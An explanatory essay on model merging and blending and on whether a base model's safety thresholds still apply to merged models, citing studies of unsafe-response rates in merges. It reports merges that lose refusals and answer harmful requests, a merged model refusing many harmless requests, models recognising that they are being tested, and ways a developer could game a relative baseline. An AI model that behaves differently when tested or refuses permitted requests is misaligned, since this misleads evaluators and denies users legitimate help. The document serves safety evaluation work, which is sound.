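# Applying a base model's safety thresholds to merged and blended AI models

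## Model merging, model blending and safety thresholds

In model merging, a developer uses a formula to combine the internal numbers of two or more finished AI models into a single model, with no further training. The merged model tends to have some of the abilities of each original. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to work from 2018 on averaging snapshots of a single training run, and describes how merging has since become a mainstream part of building large language models. In the related practice of model blending, a developer keeps the models separate and combines their outputs, or picks one of them to answer each request.

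Safety thresholds are limits that companies or governments set in advance on what a model may be able to do, or how often it may misbehave, before someone must add safeguards or hold back its release. Whoever sets a limit usually has one particular model in mind. A merged model combines several models, and it is unclear how much of a limit written for one of them still applies.

### How merging works

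A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, the fixed design that determines how the weights are used to turn input text into output text. Training adjusts the weights, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them at a given moment. Developers usually train a model first on a broad mass of text (pre-training) and then on narrower material such as conversations, computer code or medical questions (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning works like any other training except that it starts from the pre-trained weights.

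Many teams can fine-tune the same checkpoint in different ways. This shared checkpoint is called the base model, and the models combined in a merge are called component models, or parents.

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Each component model gets a share, its merge weight, and the shares add up to one:

merged weights = (merge weight 1 × weights of model 1) + (merge weight 2 × weights of model 2) + …

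If a weight is 0.10 in the base model, 0.14 in a version fine-tuned on medicine and 0.08 in a version fine-tuned on conversation, merging the two versions with merge weights of one half each gives 0.11. Merging consists of doing this calculation for every weight in the model.

People were surprised that this produces a working model at all. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned one image-recognition model 72 times with different training settings. The best single model classified 80.38% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test. Averaging all 72 models gave 79.97%, slightly worse. A "greedy soup", which adds a model only if the average does not get worse on held-out images, reached 81.03%, better than any of the individual models.

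Task arithmetic works with the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a task vector as the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights. A developer can add several task vectors to the base model, scale them up or down, or subtract one to weaken a behaviour. In the example above, the medical task vector has the entry +0.04 and the conversational one −0.02, so adding both at full strength gives 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.12.

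The two methods are closely related. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a technical report on small models for finance and the Thai language, states that a weighted average of the components equals the base model plus the same weighted average of their task vectors. In the example, adding half of +0.04 and half of −0.02 to 0.10 gives 0.11 again. This equality requires merge weights that sum to one, but task arithmetic does not. If fine-tuning had raised the model weight in the example by 0.04 in one parent and 0.03 in the other, adding both changes in full would give 0.17, which is further from the base than either parent. A merge by task arithmetic therefore need not lie between its parents, which makes it harder to use their behaviour to bound that of the merged model.

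Most other recipes modify one of these two. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one model to another along an arc instead of a straight line, because straight averaging tends to shrink the overall size of the weights. It normally handles two models at a time. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) introduced TIES in *TIES-Merging* to handle fine-tuned models that change the same weight in opposite directions. TIES discards the smallest changes (the default recipe keeps the largest 20%), finds whether the upward or downward changes to each weight are larger in total, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE discards changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate, so if it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the others by ten. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that a fine-tuned model could often lose 90% or even 99% of its changes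 this way with little effect on its abilities. Developers generally apply DARE to each parent first and then merge them with another method.

A merged model's score can depend heavily on the merging method. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, merged a medical model with a general chat model, both descended from Llama 2 7B, in four different ways. On one set of medical exam questions, the parents scored 24.07% and 35.45%. SLERP (36.91%) and plain linear merging (36.65%) beat both parents, while TIES (32.27%) and DARE combined with TIES (27.56%) fell between them. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) ranks DARE with TIES above SLERP in general but warns that the order depends on the models and settings, and on these medical questions SLERP scored higher. We therefore can't estimate a merged model's score from its parents, even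 roughly, unless we also know how the developer combined them.

### Why the parents normally share an ancestor

All these formulas combine weights that occupy the same position in each model. The parent models therefore need the same architecture, and they need a shared training history so that the paired weights play similar roles. The units in a neural network's layer can be reordered without changing what the network does, as long as their connections move with them. Two networks trained from separate random starts could thus compute nearly the same thing with their units in unrelated orders, and averaging their weights would mix unrelated parts. Fine-tuning models from the same checkpoint mostly preserves the order of their units.

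Distance matters too. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for two parents merged half and half. It concerns loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

loss of the merged model − average loss of the parents ≤ (L ÷ 8) × (distance between the parents)²

L is a constant that limits how sharply the loss can curve, and the bound assumes that both parents had more or less finished training. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually lie close together, so the right-hand side tends to be small. But they can also end up far apart. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning typically changed weights by less than 0.002, whereas long continued pre-training could change them by around 0.03, at which point DARE stopped working.

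This bound limits the rise in the chosen loss on the chosen data, but doesn't directly limit how often a model helps with dangerous requests. A merged model could have a low loss on general text and still refuse such requests much less often than one of its parents did.

Methods for merging models without a common ancestor first try to match up the models' units, but Goddard and colleagues report that these methods have been less widely adopted and less successful. Some developers assemble a model from parts of other models instead of averaging weights. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, which takes one group of components (the "routed experts") from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the rest from another DeepSeek model, V3-0324. This is still a merged model, because it is a single set of weights computed from its parents' weights.

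### Who merges models, and why

Much of the early enthusiasm came from hobbyists. MergeKit, the free software that Goddard and colleagues describe, uses a short configuration file and can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. By 2024, people had used it to make thousands of merged models. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, observed that merged models from this community increasingly dominated the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Ilharco and colleagues had earlier found 427 candidate checkpoints for a single small language model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Someone who downloads two of these may not know how, or even whether, either was tested.

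Companies merge models for more organisational reasons. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the company Cohere, explains that merging let separate teams improve different abilities at their own pace and then combine the results, and that it made the balance between abilities easy to readjust. Cohere first merged a set of specialist models, then trained a second set from the result and merged those, so the base model of the second merge was itself a merged model. Safety was one of the abilities that Cohere had to combine with others, such as coding. In a plain weighted average, giving one specialist more weight leaves less for the others, so a developer who rebalances the abilities can reduce the safety specialist's influence without intending to.

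Merging is now also used in pre-training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model made by averaging the last six checkpoints, with more weight on the later ones. The six came from a short period at the end of one training run and had similar parameters. Few people would expect such a merge to behave very differently from the last checkpoint, and it would be odd to treat it with as much suspicion as a merge of models from unknown developers on the internet.

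### Merged models and blended systems

A blended system keeps its component models intact. In an ensemble, every component processes the same input and the system averages their outputs. A router is software that sends each request to one component, perhaps a cheap model for easy questions and an expensive one for hard ones. With a fallback, a second model takes over when the first is unavailable or when a filter blocks its answer. The term "composite model" covers both merged models and blended systems.

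One entry to a competition on detecting false statements by language models used both merging and blending. *OPDAI at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (2024) reports that the team merged several accurate models into one with MergeKit and blended another group by running each model and taking a weighted sum of the resulting probabilities.

An ensemble of ten models takes ten times the compute of a merge of the same models, because it runs all ten on every input. Their accuracy can be similar. In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, the ensemble reached 81.19% on ImageNet and the greedy soup, a merged model, reached 81.03%, though the two were less alike when the models had been fine-tuned with large training steps.

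The more important difference for safety is whether the original models still run after they are combined. In a blended system they do, so a test result for one of them still describes part of the system. Averaging produces a new model in which none of them runs, and anyone who applies their old test results to it has to show whether those results are informative about it.

Models can also be combined through ordinary training, without a merge or a blend. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 combined its specialists by training a model on text they generated.

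### Four kinds of threshold

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from a model or system would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) list the usual forms as capability thresholds, compute thresholds and risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They note that risk estimates for rare catastrophes are extremely uncertain, and that capability often serves as an imperfect proxy. A somewhat different division is more useful for merged models, because much of what can go wrong in a merge concerns everyday behaviour and developers often judge a new model by comparing it with an old one.

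A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become required. Biological weapons are the best-known case. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Meaningful help to a novice is hard to observe directly, so in practice companies have to use a pass mark on a test instead.

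A behaviour limit is the highest acceptable rate of an unwanted behaviour. In safety testing, the rate is often the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, here called the unsafe-response rate and in many papers the attack success rate. An experiment by Ilharco and colleagues shows how such a limit would work. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. An automatic classifier marked 4.8% of a thousand outputs from the original model as toxic, and 0.8% of a thousand from the edited model. They set no limit, but under a limit of 1% the original would have failed and the edited model would have narrowly passed. It produced eight toxic outputs, and another sample might well have contained eleven, enough to fail. A rival method reduced the toxic share to zero by ruining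 the model's ability to use language, and a behaviour limit alone would have passed that model too.

A tolerance is how much worse than a reference model a new model may score and still pass. The reference model may be the base model, but it need not be. For example, the rule for building a greedy soup adds a candidate model only if the new average scores at least as well as the current one. That is a tolerance of zero, though for accuracy rather than safety, and the reference model changes each time a candidate is added. With a tolerance of zero, the changing reference does no harm on the test in question. If the rule allowed a loss of one percentage point at each step, ten additions could lower the score by ten points without any step failing.

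A training-compute threshold applies to the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses one to identify models for closer oversight, as did US Executive Order 14110 until it was rescinded in January 2025. Compute is appealing largely because it is easier to measure than danger, but merging two existing models takes very little compute.

None of the published rules mentioned here sets a numerical limit specifically for merged models, and there seems to be no published standard that does, so people who merge models have only limits written for other purposes. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds an unsafe-response rate of 1%, and sets a behaviour limit of 2%. Someone then averages that model with two others fine-tuned from the same base, one with a rate of 6% and one with a rate of 0.5%. Is 2% still the right limit for the merged model, and is the first model's pass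 any evidence that the merged model is safe?

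## Which parts of a threshold depend on the model it was set for

Someone who reuses an old limit may be claiming only that a merged model should be given the same test as an earlier model and held to the same limit. Or they may be making the stronger claim that the merged model doesn't need testing because the earlier model passed. Arguments for keeping a limit support only the weaker claim, because a limit can't be applied without a score to compare with it.

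Suppose a developer trains a base model to refuse harmful requests, but it still answers 3% of them harmfully on a test. The developer sets a behaviour limit of 5%, which is 2 percentage points above the base model's rate. Two teams then fine-tune the base model for their own purposes, producing parent A, with an unsafe-response rate of 2%, and parent B, with a rate of 12%. Someone else averages A and B and wants to know whether 5% is the right limit for the merged model.

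### Five parts of a threshold

The 5% limit depends on five things. The list below is a tool for analysis, not a published standard, although all five come up in the literature on AI risk.

| Part | In the invented example | Does it carry over to the merged model? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to be avoided | People getting help with violence, fraud and other crimes | Yes |
| Link from score to harm | The belief that a rate above 5% would mean too much real harm | Only if the merged model's unsafe answers are about as harmful |
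| Reference score | 3% | No |
| Testing conditions | The harmful requests, the tools allowed, the effort spent getting round refusals | The procedure does, but the exact prompts may not |
| Safety margin | The gap between 5% and the rate at which harm really becomes unacceptable | Only if the possible errors are no larger |

The part of a threshold that describes harm carries over best to a merged model. Raman and colleagues define intolerable risks as severe harm to such things as public safety, human rights and the economy, and their definition doesn't refer to how the model was built. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they suggest comparing a model's usefulness with that of internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals, so the baseline isn't a model. The amount of harm can still depend on how a developer releases a model. They point out that a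 company can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one whose weights the public has downloaded. Any downloadable model, merged or not, might therefore need a stricter limit.

The link between a test score and real-world harm is an assumption. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer could justify it by deciding how much risk is acceptable, modeling how an AI system could cause harm, and working out which capabilities would push the risk too high. It also warns that comprehensive risk models are extremely difficult to build.

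The link is looser for everyday behaviour. *AILuminate* (2025) describes an MLCommons safety benchmark that runs 12,000 harmful prompts through a system and counts the unacceptable responses. MLCommons did not develop its list of hazards for assessing the risk of actual harm, and the benchmark marks each response only as violating or not, without measuring severity. Suppose the base model's unsafe answers are mostly vague, while the merged model has gained expertise in chemistry from one of its parents. Both could give unacceptable responses to 5% of the prompts, even though the merged model could do far more damage.

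The reference score can't carry over to a merged model, because it is a fact about the base model. Writing the limit simply as "5%" would hide this. The limit would look absolute, but the developer would still have chosen it only because the base model scored 3%.

Attack prompts that a team has refined against the base model may miss the merged model's weak points, so reusing them can weaken the test even when the testing conditions are identical. *AILuminate* reports a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval used software to improve harmful prompts step by step. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, but techniques that succeeded against one system were often less effective against others. Testers should therefore repeat the procedure on the merged model, with the same time, tools and skill. Raman and colleagues recommend that elicitation, the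 effort to bring out everything a model can do, include changes a later user could foreseeably make, such as adding tools or fine-tuning away the refusals.

The safety margin is easy to confuse with the tolerance, which in the example is the 2 points between the base model's score and the limit. The margin is the distance from the limit up to the rate at which harm becomes unacceptable. A developer who sets the limit by adding 2 points to a score may not know how large the margin is. Raman and colleagues want generous margins, partly because testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities. For models whose weights will be public, they suggest setting a limit halfway to the level of a human expert.

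The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar idea. The chairs of its safety chapter describe the Code, in *AI Act Documents* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer following the Code must quantify its safety margin for gaps and limitations in its evaluations. If the evaluations of a merged model have different gaps from those of its base, the old margin needs a new justification.

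### The argument for keeping the old limit

The argument for applying the base model's limit unchanged has three premises:

1. Harm does not depend on how a developer made a model.
2. The test measures the same thing in the merged model as in the base model.
3. The safety margin still covers the error.

If all three hold, the merged model is acceptable when it scores 5% or less on the same test.

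The first premise is true, and it explains much of the argument's appeal. Someone who loses money to a fraud loses the same amount whether the fraudster used a merged model or an ordinary one. But the premise supports the argument only if the developer based the limit on harm, and in the example the developer based it on the base model's score. If the base model had scored 1%, the limit would have been 3%, even though fraud would be just as harmful.

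Many real thresholds may have this weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. An outsider can't tell from such a policy whether a limit reflects a judgement about harm or just the performance of an existing model.

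The second premise is harder to assess. *BYOL* (2026) provides some evidence that safe behaviour can survive a merge. The project merged language-specialist models with Gemma-3, a general chat model, to improve its Chichewa and Māori. On three tests of bias and toxicity, the merged models scored close to the original chat model, although the specialists had the weakest safety scores before merging. However, all three tests were in English, so they covered the original model's main use much better than the merged models' purpose, which was to serve people writing in other languages.

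When a developer sets a 5% limit on harmful answers to plainly worded requests, the limit rests on an assumption about how much worse the base model gets under attack. That assumption may not hold for a merged model. Song and Zheng warn that merged models may be more susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The base model and the merged model could both answer 3% of plainly worded requests harmfully, yet differ widely when jailbreaks are used. *AILuminate* uses prompts from naive users and from users with a basic understanding of AI safety, but none from expert attackers, who its developers expect would get a substantially higher unsafe rate.

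A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and a merged model may do it more or less often than its base.

As for the third premise, part of the error does carry over. With 1,000 test requests, a model whose true rate is 5% will usually score between 3.5% and 6.5% by chance, however it was made. Other errors come from the automatic judge that labels the responses. MLCommons considers this the largest source of error in its own benchmark. It designed the judge to avoid passing unsafe responses, so the judge wrongly flags many safe ones. The uncertainty grows as a system produces more unsafe responses, so a margin wide enough for a model at 3% may be too narrow for one nearer parent B's 12%.

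Merging can also introduce errors of its own. Song and Zheng write that merged models may show unsafe behaviours that none of their parents had, and that nobody can test every input. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) cites earlier findings that merging can sharply raise the rate of harmful responses in the worst cases. Testing the merged model would catch some of this, since a sharp rise on the tested requests would show up in the score. The margin has to cover whatever the test misses, but the developer chose its size without any merged model in mind. This seems to me the least secure of the three premises, and a developer who keeps the old margin should at least be able to say which errors it was meant to cover.

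When a premise fails, the developer loses the reason for choosing 5% and has to find another reason or another number. This doesn't show that 5% is too lenient. It might be too strict if the merged model is less capable than its base and its unsafe answers are less useful to criminals. The developer could base either choice on new measurements that directly test the link between score and harm.

### Which model is the baseline?

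One response is to drop the fixed number and rely on a tolerance alone. An advantage is that errors affecting both the merged model and its reference model partly cancel out. If the judge wrongly flags an extra 1% of all responses, a base model measured at 3% is really at 2% and a merged model measured at 5% is really at 4%, but the gap of 2 points is correct. MLCommons makes much the same point about its benchmark, which tests the reference system with the same imperfect judge as every other system.

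A limit of "no more than 2 points worse than the baseline" is undefined for a merged model until someone specifies the baseline. There are at least four candidates: the pretrained ancestor, which has had no refusal training; the aligned base, which has; the safest parent; and the least safe parent. In the invented example, the same 2-point tolerance gives a limit of 4% if parent A is the baseline and 14% if parent B is.

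Research papers also use "base model" in different ways. *When Skills Meet Safety* uses it for a model that has already had safety training, and the baseline in *BYOL* is likewise a finished chat model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, use "base" for the pretrained model. They merged pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, hoping to keep the instruction-tuned models' abilities while making them less overconfident. The pretrained model is therefore both a parent of the merged model and an ancestor of its other parent.

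Their results show how much depends on the choice. On ToxiGen, a test concerned with hateful language, a higher score means a safer model. For Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Model | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 43.2 |
| Merge, 90% weight on the instruction-tuned model | 58.2 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 86.4 |

The merge is about 28 points less safe than the instruction-tuned model, although that model had 90% of the weight. It is also 15 points safer than the pretrained model, so a developer could truthfully report either figure.

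Hu and colleagues argue for using the pretrained model as the baseline and call it the "Safety Floor". Anyone can already download it, so in their view a merge adds no new risk, and any merge of the two models must be at least as safe as the pretrained one. Their own measurements don't fully support this. For Qwen-2.5, the other model they tested, the pretrained version scored 60.3 and all nine merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3. The differences are small and may be partly noise, but they point to the merges being slightly less safe than the pretrained model. The Gemma-3 scores are less informative than they look, because they hardly change between the pretrained model and an even merge (43.2 to 43.3). They may already be at the lowest score the test can give, in which case no merge could have scored lower.

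A deeper problem with treating the pretrained model as a floor is that a merge could add to the risk even if it were no more willing to produce hateful or dangerous text. Pretrained models continue a text and often don't do what a user asks. On a test of following instructions, the pretrained Gemma-3 model scored about 19% and the merge with 90% instruction-tuned weight scored about 76%. Someone looking for harmful help would find the merge much easier to work with.

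Raman and colleagues object more generally to using existing models as the baseline, because small increases in risk can add up from release to release. They call this a slippery slope and think using such a baseline is especially bad policy for open-weight models. Small losses can add up in the same way in a greedy soup with a loose tolerance.

The aligned base is a more natural choice in the example, because the developer set the limit with that model in mind. But a merge may have no single aligned base. For instance, Cohere's two rounds of merging leave two models that could arguably count as the aligned base.

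Because the developer making a merge also chooses its parent models, using the parents as the baseline creates an incentive to choose less safe ones. If the baseline is the least safe parent, the developer can loosen the limit by adding an even less safe model. If the baseline is the safest parent, adding an exceptionally safe model tightens the limit, so the developer might leave that model out.

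MLCommons avoids this by using a general rule to choose its reference system. It considers only systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, takes the two that perform best on the benchmark, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. A system is rated "Good" if its rate of unsafe responses is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Poor" if it is at least three times as high. The reference will probably improve as models do, which would raise the standard over time. A developer being graded can't move the reference by changing the ingredients of a merge unless the merge itself becomes one of the two best systems.

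This rule wouldn't suit a company that wants to know whether a merge has damaged its own product. That company needs to compare the merged model with the product, however well the best small open models score. But the rule shows that a relative threshold can be precise, provided someone fixes the baseline before seeing the merged model's score.

### Fair to developers or fair to the public

Choosing a baseline also means choosing whom the limit is fair to. A limit can be fair to developers by holding them all to the same rule, or fair to the public by ensuring that people face no more risk from one developer's model than from another's. A single fixed limit can do both, but a relative limit can hold every developer to the same rule while allowing some models to pose much more risk than others.

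In the same invented example, suppose the owners of parents A and B each merge their model with others, and the rule allows each merge to be at most 2 percentage points worse than the owner's original model. Parent A was at 2% and its merge is at 4.5%, which is over the limit of 4%. Parent B was at 12% and its merge is at 7%, well under the limit of 14%. The same rule therefore blocks the safer merge and allows the more dangerous one to go on sale.

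A fixed limit of 5% reverses the outcome. The public gets equal protection, but B's owner can complain about failing after cutting B's unsafe-response rate by about two-fifths, when A's owner passed after more than doubling A's.

Versions of this conflict exist in policy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers following the EU Code decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must define measurable levels in advance so that they can't adjust them just before a release. Every developer has the same duty to set a limit and keep to it, but the public may get more protection from a cautious company than from a bold one. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry. Each company could then treat itself as it treats its rivals while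 everyone else became less safe.

For serious harms, equal protection seems the better aim. The victim of an attack had no say in which model the developer started from, and is not harmed any less because the new model is safer than that one. Equal treatment matters more when a company uses a tolerance to check for unintended damage to its own products, because it wants to know how much they have changed.

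A developer or regulator can also require both a fixed ceiling to protect the public and a tolerance to catch deterioration. *AILuminate* combines the two kinds of standard differently. Four of its five grades are relative to the reference system, while the top grade, "Excellent", is reserved for systems with at most 0.1% unsafe responses. In the invented example, a 5% ceiling and the 2-point tolerance would together stop both merges, A's because it had become less safe and B's because it was still not safe enough.

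## What merging does to refusal and other safety behaviour

The easiest way to estimate a merged model's unsafe-response rate is to average its parents' rates, using their merge weights. In the invented example, parent A's rate is 2% and parent B's is 12%, so the estimate for an even merge is 7%. If these estimates were accurate, a developer could check a merge against a behaviour limit before making it.

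There is some reason to expect a base model's safety thresholds to work on a merged model. A small change to a network's weights changes its outputs roughly in proportion, so a model halfway between two very similar parents should behave roughly halfway between them. This argument weakens as the parents become less similar. As the blend shifts from a safe parent to an unsafe one, the merged model could keep refusing for most of the way and then stop quite suddenly.

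### Checking merged models against the average of their parents

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, made what they believed were the first safety measurements of merged language models. They put 1,733 harmful requests to each model and used an automatic classifier to label the responses. One pair of parents was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, and MAmmoTH2, a science and maths specialist. The other was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also a chat model, and OpenBioLLM, a biomedical specialist. These are old models now, but few later experiments report parents and merges so fully. Converted from their safety scores, the unsafe-response rates were:

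| Model | Mistral and MAmmoTH2 | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat parent | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| Specialist parent | 35.2% | 51.7% |
| Midpoint of the parents | about 22% | about 27% |
| SLERP, settings tuned by hand | 24.9% | 17.7% |
| TIES, settings tuned by hand | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| TIES, automatic search for expertise | 38.4% | 20.2% |
| TIES, automatic search for expertise and safety | 21.9% | 4.0% |

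Hammoud and colleagues made seven merges of each pair without considering safety, including merges that used other methods. All seven Mistral merges were less safe than the midpoint and all seven Llama merges were safer, so generalizing from the Mistral pair would have given the wrong prediction for the Llama pair.

The midpoint is only a rough forecast here, because the paper doesn't give the merge weights behind these scores. But the weights couldn't fully explain the results, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the parents' scores, and some of the merges did. The TIES merge, at 38.4%, was less safe than either parent. With a third parent, WizardMath, two of the merges reached 51% and 52%, although the least safe parent was at 35%.

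Those last two merges came from an automatic search that tried many merge weights and kept whichever gave the best expert answers, without scoring refusals. Hammoud and colleagues then generated harmful questions, collected a refusal from any parent that would refuse, and had the search look for settings that reproduced the refusals as well as the expert answers. In the three-parent experiment, this cut the unsafe-response rate of one merge from 52% to 19%. The parents and the merging method were the same both times, so no one could have told from the parents' scores alone which result to expect.

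Making the merged models safer reduced their expertise little, if at all. The Llama merge with an unsafe-response rate of 4.0% scored 73.6% on biomedical questions, compared with 73.2% for the merge with a rate of 20.2%. When the experimenters gave expertise more influence over the search, the unsafe-response rate rose from 4.0% to 11.1% and the biomedical score didn't improve.

They also tested a seven-model merge from Hugging Face that had been downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024. Its parents had unsafe-response rates between 7% and 38%, averaging about 22%, while the merged model's rate was 47%. Component models that each pass a safety test can therefore form a merged model that fails it. In this case, that would require a limit of around 40% unsafe responses, which few developers would accept, but the parents' scores would be just as misleading under a stricter limit.

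The average does better in the simplest kind of merge, between a base model and one model fine-tuned from it. *When Skills Meet Safety*, a benchmark from August 2026, includes merges of this kind in which the merge weight is known. It took three chat models as bases and merged each with an "uncensored" version, a public fine-tune that rarely refuses. The table compares the measured unsafe-response rates with a weighted average of the two parents' rates, calculated here from the published figures:

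| Base model | Base alone | 20% uncensored: forecast, measured | 60% uncensored: forecast, measured | Uncensored alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32%, 30% | 49%, 52% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 24%, 24% | 33%, 30% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 54%, 52% | 61%, 58% | 68% |

Every forecast is within about 3 points of the measured rate. Each measured rate comes from only 50 requests, so a single response changes it by 2 points and some of the agreement may be luck. For the benchmark's merges of the same bases with a maths specialist, the same calculation was off by up to 9 points.

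The weighted average of the parents' scores can be a poor forecast of a merge's score even when the parents are closely related. When Hu and colleagues merged the pretrained and instruction-tuned Gemma-3 models, the merge with 90% instruction-tuned weight scored 58 on ToxiGen, compared with a forecast of 82. The even merge scored 43, compared with a forecast of 65. One difference is that instruction tuning turns a text predictor into a chat model, which is probably a much bigger change than removing refusals from an existing chat model.

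### When one safety behaviour crowds out another

So far, safety has been measured as a single number. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when each parent has a different safety skill. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model, one to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two with equal merge weights, so the forecast is the midpoint between the parents' scores.

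| Model | Harm level graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Midpoint of the parents | 38.9% | 44.4% | 86.9% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept nearly all of their ability to refuse but lost nearly all of their ability to grade. The forecast was far too low for refusal and far too high for grading. A team that tested only refusals would have thought the merge had gone very well, and would have missed that the merged models refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests.

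The TIES merge scored 0.6% on the grading test, while random guessing among the four levels would give about 25% if they were equally common. A model that scores this low is probably not naming a level at all, perhaps because it refuses the request. The merged model may therefore still be able to tell mild harm from serious harm internally but no longer report it. This makes no practical difference to anyone relying on the grades, but it means the test can't show whether the underlying knowledge survived.

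Choudhary and colleagues found that the two parents had changed in mostly different ways, since their task vectors were almost at right angles. The refusing parent's changes were four to five times larger in every layer, which is unsurprising given that it had trained on about 29 times as many examples. An even merge halves both sets of changes, so the larger set remains just as dominant. TIES makes this worse because it settles disagreements about the direction of a change in favour of the larger total, which was the refusing parent's in 73.5% of cases.

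To test this explanation, they retrained the refusing parent on only as many examples as the grading parent. If the size of the changes were the only cause, grading should have recovered. In the linear merge, grading stayed at 10.5% and refusal fell to 58.8%. The merge using DARE with TIES changed much more, grading 20.0% correctly and refusing only 29.2% of jailbreaks, which is below the midpoint of its parents' refusal rates. The size of the changes clearly matters, but this experiment can't isolate its effect, because the retrained parent was also worse at refusing before merging (77% instead of 88%). The experiment also covers only one pair of skills in a very small model.

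Even so, the case complicates applying the parents' test results to a merge. An ordinary decision about how much data to train one parent on changed which safety behaviour survived. The merge weights were 50% each throughout, so nobody could have seen the difference from them.

### Merging as a way to restore safety

Several groups have instead used merging to restore refusals. Fine-tuning a chat model often weakens them, even when the training material is harmless. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors. The model's rate of unsafe responses to 330 harmful requests rose from 1.2% to 38.9%. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the original chat model lowered the rate to 4.1%, and the merged model did the medical task as well as the fine-tuned one.

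This is far better than a weighted average of the two models' results. On a second set of requests, the original model was at 0%, the fine-tuned one at 30.1% and the merge at 0.3%. Farn and colleagues gave fine-tuned models a share of at least 10%, so the weighted average would be at least 3%. It was probably much higher, because they chose the share that gave the best medical performance.

Other results in the same paper are weaker. SLERP and DARE left the medical model at 24% and 23% on the first set of requests. The experimenters chose the merge weight separately for each method, so the weights may be at fault rather than the methods. With Qwen2.5-7B, medical fine-tuning had raised the rate only from 9.1% to 12.4%, and merging brought it back to 11.1%. Fine-tuning had done little damage to repair, and merging can't easily make a model safer than the chat model used in the merge.

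Adding task vectors can preserve more safety than averaging. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, MergeAlign, which adds a specialist's changes and a chat model's changes to the pretrained model, both at full strength.

Suppose a weight important for refusing is 0.10 in the pretrained model and 0.18 in the chat model, and the specialist's training left it at 0.10. Averaging the specialist and the chat model gives 0.14, which preserves only half of the safety change. MergeAlign gives 0.18, which preserves the full change. MergeAlign depends on knowing the models' common ancestor and on the two sets of changes not interfering with each other.

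In medicine and finance, merging a specialist model with a chat model evidently preserved most of the specialist's skill and the chat model's safety. On 659 adversarial requests, the medical specialist gave unsafe responses to 70.3%, the chat model to 1.2% and the merged model to 1.7%. The merged model averaged 61.3% on medical tests, against 61.4% for the specialist. A SLERP merge of the same two models gave unsafe responses to 7.7% of the requests. Results got worse when Thakkar and colleagues scaled down either the specialist's or the chat model's changes to the base model.

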